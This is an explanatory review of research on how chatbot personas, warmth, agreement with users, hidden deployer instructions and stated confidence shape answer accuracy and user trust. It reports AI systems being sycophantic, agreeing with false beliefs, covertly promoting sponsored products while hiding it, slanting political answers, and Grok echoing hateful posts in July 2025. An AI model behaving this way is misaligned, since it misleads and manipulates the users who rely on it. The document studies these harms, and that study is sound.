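For most models, the language model grading the answers rated them as more expert when the prompt included the role. In one case, a user asked for a way to predict sepsis in patients with brain and spinal injuries. Adding the words "as a data scientist" turned a generic plan into one that warned about the danger of giving fluids aggressively to patients with brain injuries, and the score for depth rose from 1.0 to 4.2 out of 5.

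Every model also became much worse at following explicit rules. This could matter to deployers whose system prompts combine a persona with a list of rules, although in these tests the user assigned the role.

Personas had a small effect on unsupported specifics, which disappeared when Ji and colleagues adjusted for length. Personas probably add such details mainly by making the model elaborate. The researchers sorted 321 unsupported specifics from the largest Qwen model; about a third were statistics and a quarter were names of institutions or other entities. They call the pattern "authoritative specificity". They did not check whether the details were false, but a figure without a source can make an answer look well researched whether or not it is true.

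Readers seem to respond to apparent expertise. In Bouyzourn and Birch's student survey, perceived expertise was one of the two strongest predictors of trust in ChatGPT, though this is only a correlation. In a small experiment with three health chatbots, reported in *Applying the Persona of User's Family Member and the Doctor* (2021), participants most trusted the one that took the persona of their own doctor. One participant said that the content of all three was fundamentally the same, but that the doctor still inspired more faith.

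A job title alone may do little to change how users judge a model. In the experiment in *Trusting Generative AI for Health Advice*, people found an "AI nurse" no more competent or benevolent than "ChatGPT", but the difference between an AI nurse and a human nurse was significant. The theory in *Media amplification, model source cues, and expectancy violation* gives some reason to expect a larger effect from such labels, since readers who cannot easily check a message can also use its source's identity as a cue. Perhaps the technical terms and exact figures in the text persuade readers more than the label above it.

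On factual questions, then, an expert persona is more likely to make an answer look expert than to make it correct. It is less certain whether people also accept more wrong answers, because these studies measured how much readers trusted the answers, not whether they relied on them.

### Warmth

The loss of accuracy is clearer with warmth. Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026), in *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, had GPT-4o make 3,667 chatbot replies from real conversations warmer, with instructions to preserve the facts. They trained five models on the rewritten replies: two sizes of Llama, Mistral-Small, Qwen-32B and GPT-4o itself. They then asked the original and warm versions of each model the same questions, all with known answers.

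Warm models made more errors on every set of questions. The increase was 8.6 percentage points for medical knowledge, 8.4 for common misconceptions, 5.4 for conspiracy theories and other disinformation, and 4.9 for trivia. The average was 7.43 points, on top of original error rates between 4% and 35%. (The abstract gives a range of 10 to 30 points, which is well above this average and seems to describe the worst conditions.)

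The user in the earlier example accepts 15 of an assistant's 20 wrong answers. If warmth raises the number of wrong answers to 27, the same user accepts about 20 of them without becoming more trusting.

The gap in errors between warm and original models grew to 11.9 points when the user's message expressed sadness, and shrank to 5.24 when it expressed admiration or deference towards the model. When users stated a wrong belief, warm models made 11 points more errors than the originals. In the paper's illustration, a user who is feeling down says that the Earth is flat, and the warm model offers sympathy and agrees. In a more dangerous example from the Oxford Internet Institute's summary of the work (2026), most models dismiss as a hoax the idea that coughing prevents a heart attack, but a warmer one might call it "an interesting response".

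Retraining can damage a model in ways unrelated to tone, so Ibrahim and colleagues checked whether something other than warmth explained the extra errors. The warm models did about as well as the originals on standard tests of knowledge and mathematics, apart from the smallest Llama on one test, and they refused harmful requests about as often. Their replies were shorter, but adjusting for length still left a difference of 6.99 points. The researchers also trained three of the models on the same conversations in a cold, concise style. Depending on the model and condition, the resulting change in error rate ranged from a 3-point increase to a 13-point decrease. Warmth itself is therefore the most likely cause of the extra errors, which a developer who ran only the standard tests would have missed.

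Most deployers would write a prompt rather than train a model. Ibrahim and colleagues also tested prompting, with Llama-70B, Qwen-32B and GPT-4o. Their preprint, *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025), gives the full prompt used with Llama and Qwen. That prompt instructed the model to behave like the user's closest and most supportive friend, to validate feelings and to change only its style of communication.

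Prompting for warmth could also reduce accuracy, though less than training did and less consistently across models and tasks. Asking a model to change only its style evidently does not guarantee that its accuracy will stay the same. The largest drops, 14 points in Qwen-32B and 12 in Llama-70B, occurred when users stated false beliefs.

Newer models have overtaken all five, and companies may have better ways to combine warmth with accuracy. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest training on examples of warm but honest disagreement, such as the replies of skilled therapists. They offer two possible reasons for the loss of accuracy: models learn from human conversation, where kindness and candour often conflict, and the people who rate replies during training may reward warmth over correctness. Either could affect newer models unless developers correct for it.

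Warmth may not increase trust much. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, asked 804 people to imagine themselves in a conflict and read a reply in either a warm, human-like style or a neutral, machine-like one. The style had no significant effect on the reply's rated quality, on trust in the model's ability or on willingness to use it again. It affected only trust in the model's integrity, and that effect depended on whether the reply took the user's side. Participants read only one reply, though, and people who talk to the same chatbot for months might respond differently.

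The best argument for warmth is that without it some people would not ask at all. *Designing Around Stigma* (2026) describes a chatbot for menstrual health whose users found it polite and warm. It wrote in Roman Urdu, which has grammatical gender, and used feminine forms for itself although its designers had not asked for them. The researchers concluded that this perceived femininity made people more willing to use the chatbot and helped make it a safe place for sensitive questions. Users checked its advice against their own experience and what relatives and friends said, and early checking often led to later trust. The 2021 experiment with health chatbots also found a benefit in comfort, since a family-member persona produced the strongest feeling of intimacy.

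An invented example shows how this benefit might weigh against the errors. Of 100 women with an embarrassing question, 30 would ask a chatbot if it were brusque and right 90% of the time, and 60 would ask if it were warm and right 85% of the time. The brusque chatbot would give 27 right answers and 3 wrong ones, and the warm one 51 right and 9 wrong. Which is better depends on how harmful the wrong answers are and on what the extra 30 women would have done otherwise. Ibrahim and colleagues also found that warmth reduced accuracy most when the user was sad, so the people who most want comfort may get the least reliable answers.

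### Agreement

A model can agree too much without being warm. Cheng and colleagues measured how often models take the user's side in personal matters, where there is usually no fact to check. They tested eleven models, which their preprint of the same name (2025) lists: GPT-5, GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 3.7, Gemini 1.5 Flash, DeepSeek-V3, three versions of Llama, two Mistral models and one Qwen. For most of the audit they calculated

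action endorsement rate = (replies that explicitly endorse the user's action) / (replies that explicitly endorse it + replies that explicitly do not)

On 3,027 general requests for advice, human advisers endorsed the action in 39% of cases, and the models' endorsement rate was 48% higher on average. On 6,560 statements about potentially harmful acts, such as forging a supervisor's signature, the models endorsed the act in 47% of cases on average.

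The formula leaves out the many replies that were neutral or endorsed an action only by implication. For the general requests, the median model had just 885 replies that counted. Cheng and colleagues found the same pattern with broader definitions, though the exact percentages depend on the definition used.

They also used 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a dispute and ask whether they were in the wrong. The researchers chose only posts in which the community had blamed the writer, but the models sided with the writer in 51% of them. In one case described by The Decoder, someone had hung their rubbish on a tree in a park without bins. The top reply on Reddit said that visitors should take their rubbish with them because there are no bins, while GPT-4o called the writer's intention to clean up "commendable". Because of how the posts were chosen, every error counted as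 siding with the writer, so the 51% could reflect lenient or poor judgement as well as flattery.

Cheng and colleagues tested how agreement affects people in three experiments with 2,405 participants in the United States. In two of them, participants imagined themselves in one of four disputes from the Reddit forum, on the side the community had ruled against, and read a reply that approved or disapproved of their conduct. One of these was the experiment with warm and neutral styles, and the other varied whether participants believed the reply came from a human or an AI.

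In the live experiment, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their past with GPT-4o for eight rounds. The model had hidden instructions to treat the user's actions either as "reasonable, justified, and morally acceptable" or as the opposite. The table shows the estimated effect of agreement compared with disagreement, in points on scales that ran up to 7.

| What participants rated | Imagined dispute, style varied | Imagined dispute, source varied | Own dispute, live chat |
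|---|---|---|---|
| Being in the right | +2.07 | +1.55 | +1.03 |
| Willingness to repair the relationship | −1.34 | −1.04 | −0.49 |
| Quality of the reply | +0.64 | +0.90 | +0.46 |
| Trust in the adviser's ability | +0.47 | +0.68 | +0.43 |
| Trust in the adviser's integrity | +0.61 | +0.68 | +0.45 |
| Willingness to use it again | +0.83 | +0.96 | +0.61 |

In the live chat, the agreeing model's ratings were 9% higher for quality, 8% to 9% higher for trust and 13% higher for willingness to return. When writing to the other person in the dispute, 50% of people who had read an agreeing reply apologised or admitted fault, compared with 75% of those who had not.

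In the imagined disputes, the agreeing reply was wrong according to the community's verdict. People therefore trusted a wrong answer more than a right one, which is worse than raising trust in both equally.

They also had trouble recognising flattery. Participants called the agreeing model "objective" or "fair" about as often as they did the disagreeing one, and the more objective they thought the adviser, the more its agreement influenced them. When they believed a human had written the reply, they trusted it more and rated it more highly, but it changed their view of the dispute no more than when they believed it came from an AI.

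The experiments had no neutral condition, partly because people often took neutral replies as approval. Some of the difference in trust may therefore come from annoyance at the disagreeing model, which had instructions to treat the user's conduct as morally unacceptable. In the live chat, nobody knew who had been at fault, so some of the people who felt more justified may have been correct. The participants also reported only what they intended to do.

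The findings have been partially replicated once. The preprint described two experiments with 1,604 people, and the experiment that varied the source later confirmed the main effects. But the same team ran it and reused the four disputes and half of the replies, so it provides little evidence about other kinds of advice.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update of GPT-4o that made ChatGPT more flattering, and there was a backlash. According to OpenAI's second account of the episode, the release began on Thursday, April 24, and finished the next day. By Sunday it was clear that the model was not behaving as the company wanted. OpenAI edited the system prompt late that night to reduce the flattery quickly, and on Monday it began a full return to the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

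Before the launch, a small number of users tried the new model and seemed to like it. OpenAI's own test results also looked good, but none of its pre-release tests measured sycophancy. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off. OpenAI gave more weight to the users' approval than to the testers' impressions, and later called this the wrong decision.

The cause was a training update that combined several changes, including the use of thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from users as an additional reward. OpenAI's early assessment was that together these changes weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. Users' ratings can favour agreeable replies, as one would expect from the experiments by Cheng and colleagues. In its first statement, OpenAI had already admitted that it focused too much on short-term feedback and did not fully account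 for how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time.

The common account instead blames a line in the system prompt. *A comparison of ChatGPT/GPT-4o's previous and current system prompts* (Willison, 2025) shows the prompt before and after the Sunday edit, using copies that an outsider had extracted. The edit replaced an instruction to "try to match the user's vibe" with one to be direct and avoid "ungrounded or sycophantic flattery". The old line seemed to be the cause because an OpenAI employee had also blamed the system message.

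It was not, and Willison later added that OpenAI had confirmed this and that, according to other observers, the line had been in the prompt for much longer. The edit was a stopgap while OpenAI withdrew the update. An instruction can curb behavior that came from training, so a new prompt can help even if the old one did not cause the problem.

The new prompt also included an instruction to engage "warmly yet honestly". The warm prompt that Ibrahim and colleagues tested did not mention honesty, so their results cannot show whether such an instruction would have protected accuracy. OpenAI published no figures on how much the edit helped in the day or so before it restored the old model.

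The trial users' approval is compatible with the later backlash, because praise that is pleasant in one reply can become tiresome, or alarming, when every idea receives it. Cheng and colleagues asked people after a single reply or conversation whether they would return, and the answers may not predict how the same people would feel after a week of constant agreement.

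## Bias and persuasion introduced through hidden instructions

A deployer's instructions can also change which side of an issue a chatbot favors or which product it recommends. Someone who asks a chatbot how a city should spend its money usually sees only one answer, so they can mistake a slant in it for what the evidence supports.

### The same fact in two places

A deployer can slant a model's answers without meaning to. Some system prompts include facts about the user, such as their age or profession, so that the model can adapt its answers. In *Position is Power*, Neumann, Zafar and colleagues (2025) tested whether it matters if such a fact comes from the deployer or the user. They tested six commercial models with 50 descriptions of people, mostly from categories that European data protection law specially protects, such as religion, health and political opinion. In one condition, the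 system prompt told the model that it was talking to, say, a Christian. In another, the user wrote "I am a Christian" and the system prompt only told the model to be a helpful assistant. In a control condition, neither the system prompt nor the user mentioned an identity.

The first experiment asked each model to write 200 words about each of the 50 groups, once for every identity the reader might have. A sentiment classifier then scored how negative each text was. For each described group j, the researchers calculated

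B_j = max_i s_ij − min_i s_ij

where s_ij is the negative sentiment in the description of group j written for reader i. A large B_j means that the model describes the group very differently depending on who is reading. The researchers averaged B_j over all groups and subtracted the user-prompt average from the system-prompt average. Sentiment scores of this kind normally run from 0 to 1.

| Developer | Smaller model | Larger model |
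|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-4o-mini: −0.003 | GPT-4o: +0.127 |
| Anthropic | Claude 3.5 Haiku: +0.227 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet: +0.335 |
| Google | Gemini 1.5 Flash-8B: +0.062 | Gemini 1.5 Pro: +0.197 |

Models' descriptions varied more with the reader's identity when it was in the system prompt than when the user stated it, except in GPT-4o-mini. The difference was larger in each developer's larger model. When the system prompt identified the user as a socialist, Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote that centrists "serve to maintain the status quo that perpetuates economic inequality". When it identified the user as a nationalist, the model wrote that centrists often lack the courage to stand up for the nation's values. When users stated these identities themselves, both got much the same neutral paragraph about people who take ideas from left and right.

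In the second experiment, the models ranked four cases by priority in each of 40 scenarios about matters such as healthcare, disaster response and legal rights. The researchers compared rankings using Kendall's τ, which without ties is

τ = (pairs in the same order − pairs in the opposite order) / (all pairs)

In five of the six models, stating the user's identity in the system prompt moved rankings further from the control than stating it in the user prompt. Claude 3.5 Haiku was the exception. In a scenario about organ transplants, Gemini 1.5 Pro ranked four cases A, B, C, D when the user said they were Black, and A, C, B, D when the system prompt said so. One of the six pairs of cases changed order, so Kendall's τ between the two rankings was (5 − 1) / 6, or about 0.67. Gemini also wrote the second answer in an imitation of Black American speech. The user was not one of the patients, so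 their identity should not have affected the ranking.

The study's design does not fully support the claim in the paper's title. The system prompt gave the reader's identity and also told the model to answer in a way that "stays true to the nature of this identity". The user prompt contained no such instruction, which may well lead a model to disparage centrists when answering a socialist, whichever prompt it appears in. Separating the effect of the instruction from the effect of placement would require identical wording in both prompts, which is how Balp-Straffon and colleagues measured the effect of rank. B_j also depends on only the two most extreme of 50 readers, and all six models date from 2024.

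The cause hardly matters to a deployer, though. One sentence that might pass for ordinary personalisation was enough to make a factual description partisan, and the reader would not have known the sentence existed.

### Political slant

Readers' views shift towards a model's slant. Fisher, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *Biased LLMs can Influence Political Decision-Making*, recruited 299 Americans, about half Democrats and half Republicans, to talk to GPT-3.5 Turbo. Hidden text in front of each message gave the model a liberal slant, a conservative slant or none. Participants used the model to learn about obscure topics such as covenant marriage. They also played a mayor dividing money between public safety, education, veterans and welfare, showed the model their budget, and then revised it.

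Democrats who consulted the conservative version cut education spending by an average of 5.7 percentage points and raised spending on veterans by 5.5. Republicans who consulted the liberal version cut public safety spending by 6.6 points and raised education spending by 5.0. All four changes differed significantly from those made by people who used the neutral version. The conversations averaged only five messages.

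Opinions also moved, though less evenly. On topics that liberals usually support, the conservative version roughly quadrupled the odds of a shift to the right in both parties (coefficients of 1.44 for Democrats and 1.42 for Republicans). The liberal version had no significant extra effect on those topics, perhaps because the neutral version had already moved people to the left.

The slanted versions used much the same persuasive techniques as the neutral one, but the conservative version stressed the safety of citizens and the sacrifices of veterans, while the liberal one stressed equity and the vulnerable. An answer can be slanted like this even if every sentence is true, so checking the facts would not reveal the problem.

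In *A Crowdsourced Study of ChatBot Influence in Value-Driven Decision Making Scenarios*, Wise, Zhou and colleagues (2025) tested framing more directly, using three GPT-4 Turbo chatbots that gave the same accurate facts about US defence spending. One framed the facts to favour cuts, one framed them to favour increases, and one stayed neutral. Among the 336 participants, those who had at least six exchanges with a slanted chatbot shifted their preferences towards the position it favoured, compared with those who used the neutral one.

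In Wise and colleagues' study, a third of the conservatives who talked to a chatbot favouring cuts to defence spending kept or hardened their position, as did over half of the liberals who talked to one favouring increases. Fisher and colleagues had found that people moved towards the views of the other party's model. The subject may explain the difference, since most people already have a view on defence spending and few have one on covenant marriage, which Fisher and colleagues asked about. However, Wise and colleagues call their study exploratory, and 178 of the 514 people they recruited dropped out or did not finish, which could distort the result if people who disliked their chatbot were more likely to leave.

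Both studies measured opinions immediately after a single conversation. Moving five points of an imaginary budget does not show that a participant would vote differently, and the change may fade within days. Some evidence suggests that such effects can last. Wise and colleagues cite a large experiment by Hackenburg and colleagues in which some of the persuasion persisted weeks later. In that experiment, prompts that made the model pack its replies with information persuaded people most, and greater persuasiveness sometimes came with lower accuracy.

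### Products inside answers

A deployer may also use hidden instructions to make money. Tang, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *GenAI Advertising*, built a chatbot that guessed a user's interests from the conversation, picked a matching product and instructed the model to work it into the reply. They gave 179 people a version with no advertisements, a version with unlabelled advertisements, or a version with a small "Sponsored" link beneath each reply that contained an advertisement. Each version ran on either GPT-4o or GPT-3.5.

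When the chatbot used GPT-4o, people rated the version with unlabelled advertisements as more credible and more helpful than the version without advertisements. Between 67% and 88% of the people in the advertising groups noticed products or brands, but many did not recognise them as advertising. Some thought the product links were references, and one praised the chatbot for drawing on "credible sources". When another participant asked for a cover letter, the chatbot promoted the design tool Canva in the letter.

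The instructions to advertise did not improve the answers. Scores stayed about the same on four of six standard tests and fell slightly on the other two, including from 64.6% to 62.2% on general knowledge. A language model that graded longer replies gave the advertising version lower marks in every category. But the evidence that the answers seemed more credible without being better is thin, because each group had only about 30 people and the tests used GPT-4o-mini, a model none of the participants used.

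In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) asked 2,012 American e-book readers to pick a book to receive from a catalogue of 5,495. Some used a search page, and the others talked to a chatbot that ran on one of five models: Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.2, DeepSeek v3.2, Qwen3 235b or Gemini 3 Pro. The software secretly marked a random fifth of the books as sponsored, so sponsorship was unrelated to how well a book suited the reader. Readers unaffected by promotion would pick a sponsored book about 20% of the time.

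| What participants used | Chose a sponsored book | Detection score |
|---|---|---|
| Search page, sponsored books first | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chatbot, sponsored books first, neutral descriptions | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chatbot told to persuade | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| Chatbot told to persuade, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chatbot told to persuade and to hide it | 40.7% | 9.5% |

A participant's detection score is the share of the books they named as promoted that were in fact sponsored, or zero if they noticed no bias. Scores were low mainly because few people suspected anything. Only 22.3% of those who talked to the openly persuasive chatbot reported any bias, and 14.6% of those whose chatbot was instructed to hide it. People who did notice bias could usually name the right books.

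Replacing a search page with a chatbot did not by itself significantly change the share of sponsored choices. That share more than doubled when the chatbot was instructed to persuade. The five models did not differ significantly, so the effect is not limited to old or small models.

The models praised the sponsored books lavishly, but their treatment of the unsponsored books better predicted what people chose. They attached caveats to the unsponsored books or described them in a flat line or two. Descriptions of sponsored books were 67 words longer on average. Readers would normally take a caveat as a sign that the chatbot is being careful, but the models placed caveats mostly on unsponsored books. Provably false claims were rare. Salvi and colleagues did not assign these tactics at random, so they cannot say how much each one affected people's choices.

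It is less clear that the readers were worse off. When offered a dollar instead of the book, between 30% and 39% kept the book, with no significant difference between the groups. After the researchers revealed which books were sponsored, that share fell by about 5 percentage points in the groups with a persuasive chatbot and by only 1.2 in the search group. All the books came from lists of popular titles, so a poor match did little harm, but it could do more with a loan or a medicine.

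Laboratory instructions tend to be cruder than a company's would be. Tang and colleagues advertised in every reply where a product was even remotely relevant, and Salvi and colleagues' main condition simply told the model to push the sponsored products. A company that wanted to keep its customers would probably write something closer to the instruction to persuade and hide the persuasion, so 40.7% may be a better guide to commercial practice than 61.2%. However, a company could also match products to customers, which the experiment couldn't do because it chose the sponsored products at random.

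### Whether warnings or knowledge of AI help

In the experiment by Fisher and colleagues, noticing a model's slant did not protect people from it. Of the participants who used a slanted model, 54% said afterwards that it was probably or definitely biased, but their opinions and budgets shifted about as much as those of the rest. The sample may have been too small to reveal a modest benefit from noticing. The researchers also counted how often people missed bias but not how often they saw bias in a model that had none, so the 54% may include people who would call any chatbot biased.

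People who said they knew more about AI than the general public shifted their opinions somewhat less in a few comparisons, most clearly among Democrats discussing topics that conservatives support. This only weakly supports teaching people about AI, because the participants rated their own knowledge and received no training. People who follow AI may also differ from others in many ways, including how firmly they hold their opinions.

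Telling people about a commercial motive in advance did little. Salvi and colleagues warned one group that the chatbot would promote some books and labelled those books throughout, yet 55.5% still chose a sponsored one. That rate was not significantly different from the unwarned group's, though the two groups took part some weeks apart. In Tang and colleagues' experiment, about half of the people shown a "Sponsored" link did not notice it. Some participants asked the chatbot about the advertising, and one complained that it had denied being paid.

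A warning about political bias had a much larger effect. In *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities*, DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026) studied 2,144 Americans who held an economic belief that most academic economists reject, such as that tax cuts pay for themselves. GPT-4.1, instructed to be persuasive but truthful, tried to talk them out of it over three rounds. Agreement with the belief fell by 1.20 points on a five-point scale among people who saw no warning. It fell by 0.86 points, or 28% less, among those who had first read that ChatGPT's training data favoured the other party and seen its chief executive pictured with a politician from that party. In the warned group, 22.1% gave up the belief entirely, compared with 34.4% of those who saw no warning.

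Warned participants wrote more and argued more, which suggests that the warning gave them a position to defend. A "Sponsored" label gives shoppers nothing comparable to defend, which may be why it had so little effect.

However, the warning did not make people better at judging the arguments. If the economists are right, it led people to reject correct answers, which is under-reliance. The warning was about the source and unrelated to the quality of the arguments, so it would presumably have weakened false arguments too, but DiGiuseppe and Robison did not test any.

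### Grok in July 2025

Grok, the chatbot that xAI runs on the social network X, is the best-documented case of such instructions in a public product. In May 2025, xAI was instructing Grok in its system prompt not to defer automatically to mainstream authority or media, according to Fortune (2025). xAI went further over the July 4 weekend, instructing Grok to "assume subjective viewpoints sourced from the media are biased" and not to avoid politically incorrect claims, according to PolitiFact.

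On July 8, Grok posted antisemitic replies, praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler". It would be natural to blame the new instructions, but xAI gave a different cause. In the statement quoted in Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025), the company explained that an update to other code, at about 11 p.m. Pacific time on July 7, had accidentally brought back a set of old instructions. They were live for 16 hours. By experimenting with the wording, xAI traced the behaviour to three lines:

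- one that described Grok as "not afraid to offend people who are politically correct"
- one that told it to understand the tone, context and language of a post and reflect them in its reply
- one that told it to reply like a human and keep the reply engaging

According to xAI, these lines made Grok put engagement ahead of its values in some cases and echo hateful posts in the same thread. Only the first line has political content. The other two are style requests that could appear in any deployer's prompt, and they did harm because the posts Grok was imitating were hateful. An instruction to match the user's tone carries the same risk of sycophancy on a smaller scale.

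This is xAI's own diagnosis, and outsiders could not have reached it from the company's published prompts. Willison found that the line about offending people appears nowhere in the history of those prompts.

Other accounts confuse the July incident with an earlier one. In May, Grok brought up "white genocide" in South Africa in replies on unrelated subjects, including a video of a cat drinking water. *xAI updated Grok to be more 'politically incorrect'* reports that the company said then that someone had changed the system prompt in breach of internal policy. Neumann and colleagues, in their study of what system prompts contain, attribute the July incident to "unauthorized changes", but xAI's July statement describes a faulty update and mentions no intruder or rogue employee.

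The same study reproduces the edits that xAI published over the following week:

| Date | Edit | Wording |
|---|---|---|
| July 9 | Removed | "should not shy away from making claims which are politically incorrect" |
| July 12 | Added | may be politically incorrect if well substantiated; "not afraid to make fair and rational criticisms" |
| July 15 | Removed | a sense of dry humour, and "You never parrot the crap from context" |
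| July 15 | Added | "Responses must stem from your independent analysis" |

Within three days, xAI had restored a version of the permission it had just removed. The last edit addressed a separate fault in a new model, Grok 4. Willison (2025) quotes xAI's explanation that when users asked "What do you think?", the model reasoned that an AI has no opinions and searched for what xAI or its owner, Elon Musk, had said. xAI added an instruction not to rely on the stated beliefs of Musk, xAI or earlier versions of Grok. Like OpenAI's edit during the GPT-4o episode, this was a quick patch for behaviour that the model had produced by itself. According to The Decoder (2025), a comment in the prompt read "a fix to the underlying model is in the works".

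People noticed the extreme "MechaHitler" replies within hours, but a subtler change in Grok's answers was probably harder to spot. The New York Times put the same questions to Grok under successive versions of the prompt, and The Decoder reports that by July 11 the answers had moved to the right on more than half of them, especially on government and the economy. Answers on abortion and discrimination still leaned left, so the prompt had not overridden everything the model learned in training. After the July 6 edit, Grok answered one of the newspaper's questions by saying that data since 2016 linked the left with more violent incidents. A user who asked only that week would have had no sign that this answer was new. Nobody measured how these answers affected users' opinions.

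## Fluent wording, length and stated confidence

Readers often have only the text of a chatbot's answer to judge it by. Ease of reading is a poor guide, but answers also contain more explicit signals of reliability, such as "I am sure", "probably" or a long explanation. These signals would be useful if their strength matched how likely the answer is to be right.

### How well readers judge a model's answers

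A language model gives each possible next token a probability, and researchers can use these probabilities to measure the model's confidence. For a multiple-choice question, they take the probabilities of the letters A to D, scale them to add up to 1 and use the highest as the confidence score. Chatbots don't normally show this score to users.

In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) compared a model's confidence in its answers with readers' confidence in them. (The paper was later published in *Nature Machine Intelligence*; UC Irvine, 2025.) In the paper's illustration, the right answer to a question is A. The model's confidence in answer C is 0.46, but a person who reads its explanation puts the chance that C is right at 0.95.

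The 301 participants, all US residents, each read 40 answers with explanations and estimated the probability that each was right. Some saw multiple-choice questions from MMLU, answered by GPT-3.5 or Google's PaLM 2. Others saw trivia questions answered by GPT-4o mini, which the paper mostly calls GPT-4o. The researchers chose questions that covered the whole range of model confidence, so the models were right only 50% to 63% of the time. On a larger sample of the trivia questions, GPT-4o mini was right 85% of the time.

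Steyvers and colleagues used two measures. Expected calibration error (ECE) sorts the estimates into bins, such as all those between 90% and 100%, and averages the distance between confidence and accuracy:

ECE = Σ_m (|B_m| / N) × |conf(B_m) − acc(B_m)|

Here |B_m| is the number of estimates in bin m, N is the total number of estimates, conf(B_m) is the bin's average confidence, and acc(B_m) is the share of answers in the bin that are right. A perfectly calibrated reader scores 0.

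The area under the curve (AUC) is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer gets a higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one:

AUC = [1 / (N_right × N_wrong)] × Σ_i Σ_j I(C_i > C_j)

C_i is the confidence in right answer i, C_j is the confidence in wrong answer j, and I is 1 if C_i is higher than C_j and 0 otherwise, except that ties normally count as a half. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

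Suppose a reader gives 20 answers a 95% chance of being right, and 12 of them are. The reader gives another 20 answers a 65% chance, and 11 are right. The reader's ECE is ½ × 0.35 + ½ × 0.10 = 0.225, and the AUC is 0.53. In an earlier example, a user gave every answer from an 80% accurate assistant an 80% chance of being right. That user has a perfect ECE of 0, but an AUC of 0.5, which is no better than chance.

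The calibration gap is the difference between how well the model's confidence is calibrated and how well the readers' confidence is. The discrimination gap is the difference in how well the two separate right answers from wrong ones. The table shows both gaps, and its rows for matched wording come from a second experiment, described below.

| | GPT-3.5 | PaLM 2 | GPT-4o mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| ECE, model confidence | 0.104 | 0.154 | 0.141 |
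| ECE, readers of default explanations | 0.264 | 0.291 | 0.165 |
| ECE, readers of matched wording | 0.150 | 0.225 | 0.111 |
| AUC, model confidence | 0.751 | 0.746 | 0.781 |
| AUC, readers of default explanations | 0.589 | 0.602 | 0.593 |
| AUC, readers of matched wording | 0.694 | 0.652 | 0.689 |

Readers of the default explanations were only slightly better than chance at telling right answers from wrong ones, although the models' own probabilities separated the two fairly well. With GPT-3.5 and PaLM 2, readers were also much too confident overall. With GPT-4o mini, the calibration gap almost disappeared (0.165 against 0.141), but the discrimination gap was the largest of the three. A better model can therefore bring readers' average confidence close to the model's actual accuracy without helping them find its errors.

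Readers seem to have this difficulty with newer models too. *When Should I Trust This?* (2026) found that people trusted a chatbot's right answers only 0.084 standard deviations more than its wrong ones before they learned which were right. *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026) suggests that this is partly because the features of an explanation that people trust differ from those that predict a correct answer.

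### Matching the wording to the model's confidence

In their second experiment, Steyvers and colleagues had the models write explanations that began "I am not sure", "I am somewhat sure" or "I am sure". Each step up in stated certainty clearly raised readers' confidence. Each question appeared with every version, so at this stage the wording was unrelated to the model's actual confidence.

The researchers then simulated a chatbot whose wording reflects its confidence by keeping only the ratings where the two matched. For GPT-3.5, that meant "not sure" up to a confidence of 0.65, "somewhat sure" up to 0.75 and "sure" above that. In this subset, readers' calibration and discrimination both improved, as the table shows.

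These figures are somewhat inflated because the researchers picked the cut-off points that gave the best results on the same data. Across all the cut-offs they tried, the AUC for GPT-3.5 averaged 0.649 rather than 0.694, which is still better than the 0.589 for default explanations. However, no participant used a chatbot whose wording followed its confidence, so nobody could learn over time that "not sure" reflected lower confidence.

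Better judgement also did not lead to better answers. In the multiple-choice experiments, participants gave their own answer after reading the model's, and 82% of the time they chose the same one. When they chose a different one, they were right 33% of the time and the model was right 39% of the time. Knowing that an answer is doubtful helps only someone who can find a better one, and these participants had no special knowledge and could rely only on what they knew and what the model wrote. People who know the subject are harder to mislead. The question-answering teams in *AI, Take the Wheel* adopted wrong AI advice in only 1.7% of the cases where they had initially been right.

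### Length and layout

Steyvers and colleagues also varied the length of GPT-3.5's explanations. Long explanations had a median of 115 words and short ones 34, while bare statements such as "I am sure that the answer is [A]" had about nine. Readers were most confident in long explanations and least confident in bare statements. However, they were no better at telling correct answers from incorrect ones with long explanations (AUC 0.54) than with bare statements (AUC 0.57), and there was moderate statistical evidence of no real difference between the two.

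*Legal Research Bench* (2026) found that models that wrote longer answers to legal questions tended to be more accurate, with a rank correlation of about 0.7. This seems to be because more capable models happened to write more. GPT-5.5 came second in accuracy even though its answers were among the shortest, at about 990 words. Within a single model, shorter answers can be better. *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (2025) repeated the same instruction in many simulated conversations and found that on five of six tasks, performance was 10% to 50% higher in the conversations with the shortest replies. Most people use one or two chatbots, so they usually compare answers from the same model, where a longer answer may be no more accurate, or even less accurate.

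It is less clear whether length still sways people who read newer models' answers. In *Not Too Short, Not Too Long*, Friedman, Wang and colleagues (2026) had 24 professionals judge 15 pieces of reasoning by GPT-5, seven of which contained a planted error. The answers ran from 42 to 150 words.

| Length of answer | Spotted the error (95% interval) | Accepted a right answer (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
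| Short | 25% (13–42%) | 72% (53–85%) |
| Medium | 54% (36–71%) | 81% (72–88%) |
| Long | 31% (17–49%) | 80% (54–93%) |

Medium-length answers did best on both counts. However, the intervals are wide, and seven wrong answers leave only a few for each length, so one especially obvious mistake among the medium ones could have produced much of the difference. A real effect would be plausible, since short answers may give readers too little to check and long ones may tire them out. The researchers also put each error in the conclusion and left the reasoning before it intact, so readers could find it by noticing a contradiction, whereas many real errors are in the reasoning itself.

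*Personalized to Persuade* (2026) found that neither length nor readability predicted how much a chatbot persuaded people. But its personalised answers were only 21 words longer than the others and also differed in content, so the experiment could not isolate the effect of length. Perhaps readers respond to the difference between nine words and a hundred but ignore smaller differences.

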